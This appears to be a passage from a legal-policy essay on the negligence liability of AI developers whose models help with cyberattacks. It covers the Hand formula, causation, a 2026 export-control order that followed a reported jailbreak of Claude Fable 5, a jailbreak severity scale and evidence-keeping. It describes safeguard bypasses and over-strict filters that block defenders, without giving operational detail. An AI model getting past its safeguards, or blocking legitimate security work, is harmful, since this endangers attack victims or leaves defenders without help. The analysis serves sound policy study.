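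Defenders could object that the checks are too strict. A developer might apply condition 6 to every security question because one procedure is simpler than two. A student who wants to understand a published flaw would then have to provide a passport and a letter. The statute could prevent this by stating that explaining public information and repairing software never require the checks.

### What the clause leaves open

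The clause does not oblige a developer to help anyone. It removes one reason to refuse, but a company that fears bad publicity more than regulators may keep blocking testers. A state legislature also cannot change the CFAA or the laws of other countries. A researcher in Berlin who meets every condition in a California statute still has to worry about section 202a of the German Criminal Code.

The clause works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer of a downloaded model cannot make the checks required for exploit work to be protected. The rest of the clause still helps by confirming that the act does not require the developer to remove abilities that honest researchers use. Whether the developer should have published such a model at all is a separate question, outside the scope of a clause about research.

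Victims can still sue the developer for negligence. If a forged letter and a corrupt manager together deceive it, the hospital's patients can bring a claim, and the developer can use the record of its call to show that it took care. A legislature that wanted to encourage more help for defenders could bar those claims too, but the patients would then bear the losses from a fraud they had no chance to detect, while the developer kept the subscription fee. A rebuttable presumption would be a fairer compromise. The court would assume that a developer that made the checks had acted reasonably, unless the patients could show that it ignored a specific warning, such as a sudden change of target.

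## Judging whether the care taken was enough

Unless a legislature creates a presumption like that one, a court has to decide for itself whether a developer took reasonable care. This is the question of breach, and it arises only if the developer owed the victim a duty.

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often start with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank while nobody was on board. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone there, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the Hand formula, someone who skips a precaution is careless if

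B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it would avert. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stricter filter would cost a developer $6 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 3% to 2%. The filter would save other people an average of $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion), so a developer that would not pay for it would be in breach.

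Now suppose the filter also delays outside defenders, which costs them $8 million a year. The total cost is then $14 million, and a careful developer would leave the filter off. But if the filter cut the chance of an attack by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1, it would save $15 million, and a careful developer would turn it on. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

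A court could count the $8 million. Ramakrishnan cites the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which weighs a risk against the "social utility" of the defendant's conduct. That utility includes helping defenders, even if the developer earns little from doing so. If the $8 million includes losses from break-ins at systems that defenders repaired late, the case for counting it is stronger, because the filter would be causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

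It is less certain that a jury would count the harm from slower repairs. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, without a formula. Jurors would hear from the hospital that lost its records, but not from administrators elsewhere whose repairs took two days longer. The developer would have to prove those delays, and its figures would be more convincing if it had collected them before the hospital sued.

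The formula can also require a developer to spend more than it would choose to. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

| Step | Extra cost | Expected harm averted | Expected saving to a developer that can lose only $5 billion |
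|---|---|---|---|
| No programme to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

All three steps pass the Hand test. But if the law made the developer pay however careful it had been, a purely self-interested company would stop at the basic programme, because once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs it nothing more. A negligence rule gives the company a reason to go further, because a developer that takes all three steps may owe nothing.

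Sometimes no available precaution is good enough. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A successful jailbreak therefore does not by itself prove carelessness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot help when no reasonable precaution is left to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

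### Custom, statutes and promises

Jurors may find it easier to compare a developer with its competitors than to multiply probabilities. If the other leading developers check their models' answers with classifiers, a developer that does not will have to explain why. Following industry custom is evidence of care, but it is not conclusive, as Judge Hand held in the 1932 case of the tugboats without working radios.

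Industry custom is a rough guide for AI developers because there are few of them and they change their safeguards often. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, block different security requests. A court should compare a developer with its competitors at the time of the attack, since a filter that was typical in July may look weak by September. A custom can be too strict as well as too lax. If every developer blocks penetration testers because it fears lawsuits, the practice becomes customary without anyone having shown that it prevents attacks.

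Many American courts treat an unexcused breach of a relevant safety statute as negligence in itself, but the victim must still show that the breach caused the injury. A developer that published its safety framework a month late has broken SB 53, but the delay probably did not help anyone hack a hospital. Complying with a law like SB 53 is weak evidence of care because the law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

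A developer's own promises can be more revealing. Courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, because companies might otherwise stop setting themselves strict rules. For a similar reason, under American evidence rules a victim generally cannot use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness. A developer can therefore tighten a filter after an attack without conceding that the old one was inadequate. But if the developer denies that a better filter was feasible, the victim can use the change to show that it was.

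### Whether better care would have prevented the attack

A hospital that proves breach must also prove that the breach caused its loss. It has to show that the attacker would probably have failed if the developer had taken proper care, so proving only that the attacker used the model is not enough.

The invented filter shows how hard this can be. Cutting the yearly chance of an attack from 3% to 2% would stop one attack in three. If the $1 billion attack happens, the filter would probably not have prevented it. A victim who had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities would therefore lose, even though the developer was plainly careless on the first set of figures. Under that rule, developers would not be liable for skipping a precaution that prevents less than half of attacks.

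Courts often avoid this result by relaxing the proof they require. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a naval hospital had prescribed an overdose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient towards cyberattack victims who have strong evidence of breach but unclear evidence of what the model contributed. The drawback is that a developer may have to pay for attacks that a better filter would not have stopped.

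The developer may also argue that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. This is a good defence if a free scanner would have found the flaw in seconds, but a weaker one if the model wrote a difficult exploit. In the tests that Reuters reported, the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well behind it at building exploits. Test scores are averages, though, and the jury has to decide what this attacker could have done against this hospital without the developer's model.

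If courts always accepted this argument, it would excuse every developer. Suppose three companies carelessly offer models that could each have written the exploit. The company whose model wrote it could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used one of the other two, and either of those companies could have said the same in its place. The hospital would recover nothing. Courts have long rejected a similar excuse when two fires merge and burn down a house. Each person who carelessly started a fire is liable if that fire would have been enough by itself to destroy the house. The comparison is imperfect because both fires reached the house, whereas only one model wrote the exploit.

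A fairer rule would depend on why the alternative was available. A developer could cite a public scanner in its defence, or an open-weight model that nobody can recall, but not a competitor's model that was available only because the competitor had also been careless. Some victims would still go uncompensated once a capable open model exists, but even a developer that guarded its own model perfectly could not have protected them.

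The availability of other models also affects whether a developer has breached its duty. If half the attackers whom the filter blocks switch to another model, the filter prevents $5 million in harm instead of $10 million and no longer justifies its $6 million cost. Yet if every developer reasons this way, none installs a filter, even where filters on all their models would have left attackers with no unfiltered model to switch to. A legislature can solve that problem by requiring the same precaution from every developer, which a court deciding one developer's case can't easily do.

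Some victims will know that an attacker used AI but not whose model it was. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let people harmed by a pregnancy drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not tell which company had made the pills. That approach suits interchangeable pills better than AI models, which differ in ability and safeguards.

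### The export-control order on Fable 5

Governments sometimes have to judge a developer's care within hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order came after the Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, then spoke to the Treasury secretary. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

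Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, presidential adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after chief executive Dario Amodei refused. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in time, so it could comply only by withdrawing the model.

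Officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and they had other worries. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had also lost some officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users that the government had approved.

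Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic's later tests found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, as could Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

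Security professionals largely took Anthropic's side. Dozens signed an open letter on 14 June, and the total soon passed 100. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. According to SC Media, they also argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some critics of the order still wanted the government to have this kind of power. AI Village helped write the letter, but its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that states may regulate their companies. The blogger thezvi called the episode stupid in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and that officials deserve some deference when they assert an emergency.

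The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the restrictions to foreign nationals of every country. It also questions whether answering a prompt exports the model, since the user never sees the model's parameters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says the government gave no public reasons.

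Anthropic's evidence was better but not conclusive. Its comparison showed that weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, but it could not rule out that the same technique would draw out something worse, and officials had reason to worry about that on 12 June. A pause of a day or two, while neutral testers tried the technique on harder targets, would have been easy to defend. The Commerce Department already had suitable testers in CAISI. A suspension of more than two weeks, without written details of the concern, is much harder to justify.

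The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocked the technique but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

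If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, the new classifier prevented almost no harm, and the Hand formula would not have required it. The classifier may have been worthwhile if the bypass technique could also have worked on harder flaws. Either way, the programmers it interrupted bore part of the burden of ending the dispute.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic blamed the dispute partly on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores each jailbreak on four axes.

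| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker who knows the technique still needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
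| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, or if a fix would take a long time.

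A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would be CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon bypass would apparently be CJS-0 too.

This makes the scale useful for deciding what to fix first, but it also allows an argument that could excuse every developer. If ten models can write the same dangerous exploit once jailbroken, assessors might give each jailbreak a low score because the other nine models are available. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scale, does nearly the opposite and rates a technique as more severe if it works on more models. A drafter could combine the two scales by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that attackers can use without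 a jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber draws other criticisms from the history of CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. CVSS scores became a common language, but they were a poor guide to what to repair first because they left out whether attackers were using a flaw and how exposed a particular system was. The CJS scale likewise leaves out what a model is connected to. The same jailbreak matters far more on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The article also objects that the companies drafting the scale make the models it will be used to judge. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit security group developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS. Its author discloses being a founding member of the AIVSS project.

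The scale also leaves out the burden a fix would place on defenders, so a high score is a reason to act quickly but does not show which fix is reasonable. Anthropic called the scale an early draft and does not appear to have published a revision.

### Records a developer should keep

A developer that wants to prove its care will need records from before the attack, since explanations written afterwards are easy to doubt.

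| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's hacking ability, compared with other tools available on that date | Which misuse the developer could foresee, and the model's capability gain |
| Options considered for each filter, with the attacks caught, legitimate requests blocked and estimated costs of each | Whether the developer weighed both kinds of error |
| Names of those who approved the release, and any objections | Who knew about a risk and how they answered it |
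| Every version of the safeguards, with the dates it was in use | What protection was running during the attack |
| Each jailbreak report, with the time it arrived, attempts to reproduce it, its severity score and the response | Whether the developer acted quickly enough |
| Published promises, with evidence that the developer kept them | Whether its practice matched its policy |

If possible, the developer should keep old safeguards in working order. An expert could then run the attacker's requests through the filter that was in use and through the stricter one the victim says was necessary. The results would be much better evidence of causation than two engineers' opinions.

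Like monitoring logs, these records can hurt the developer. Ramakrishnan notes that a company shown to have known of a risk may face punitive damages as well as compensatory ones. The incentive to avoid leaving evidence also affects how developers release models. A hosted model leaves logs that can tie the developer to an attack, while an open-weight model run on a criminal's own computer usually leaves the developer with none. The requirement to prove causation can therefore favor developers who choose the riskier kind of release. Courts could reduce that advantage by treating the loss of traceability as one of the risks the developer had to justify.

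Logs may also be deleted before anyone discovers an attack. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, but a hospital may not discover a break-in for months, so a developer should keep flagged sessions for longer. Once a developer has reason to expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to stop deleting anything relevant, and a judge may penalise it if it doesn't.
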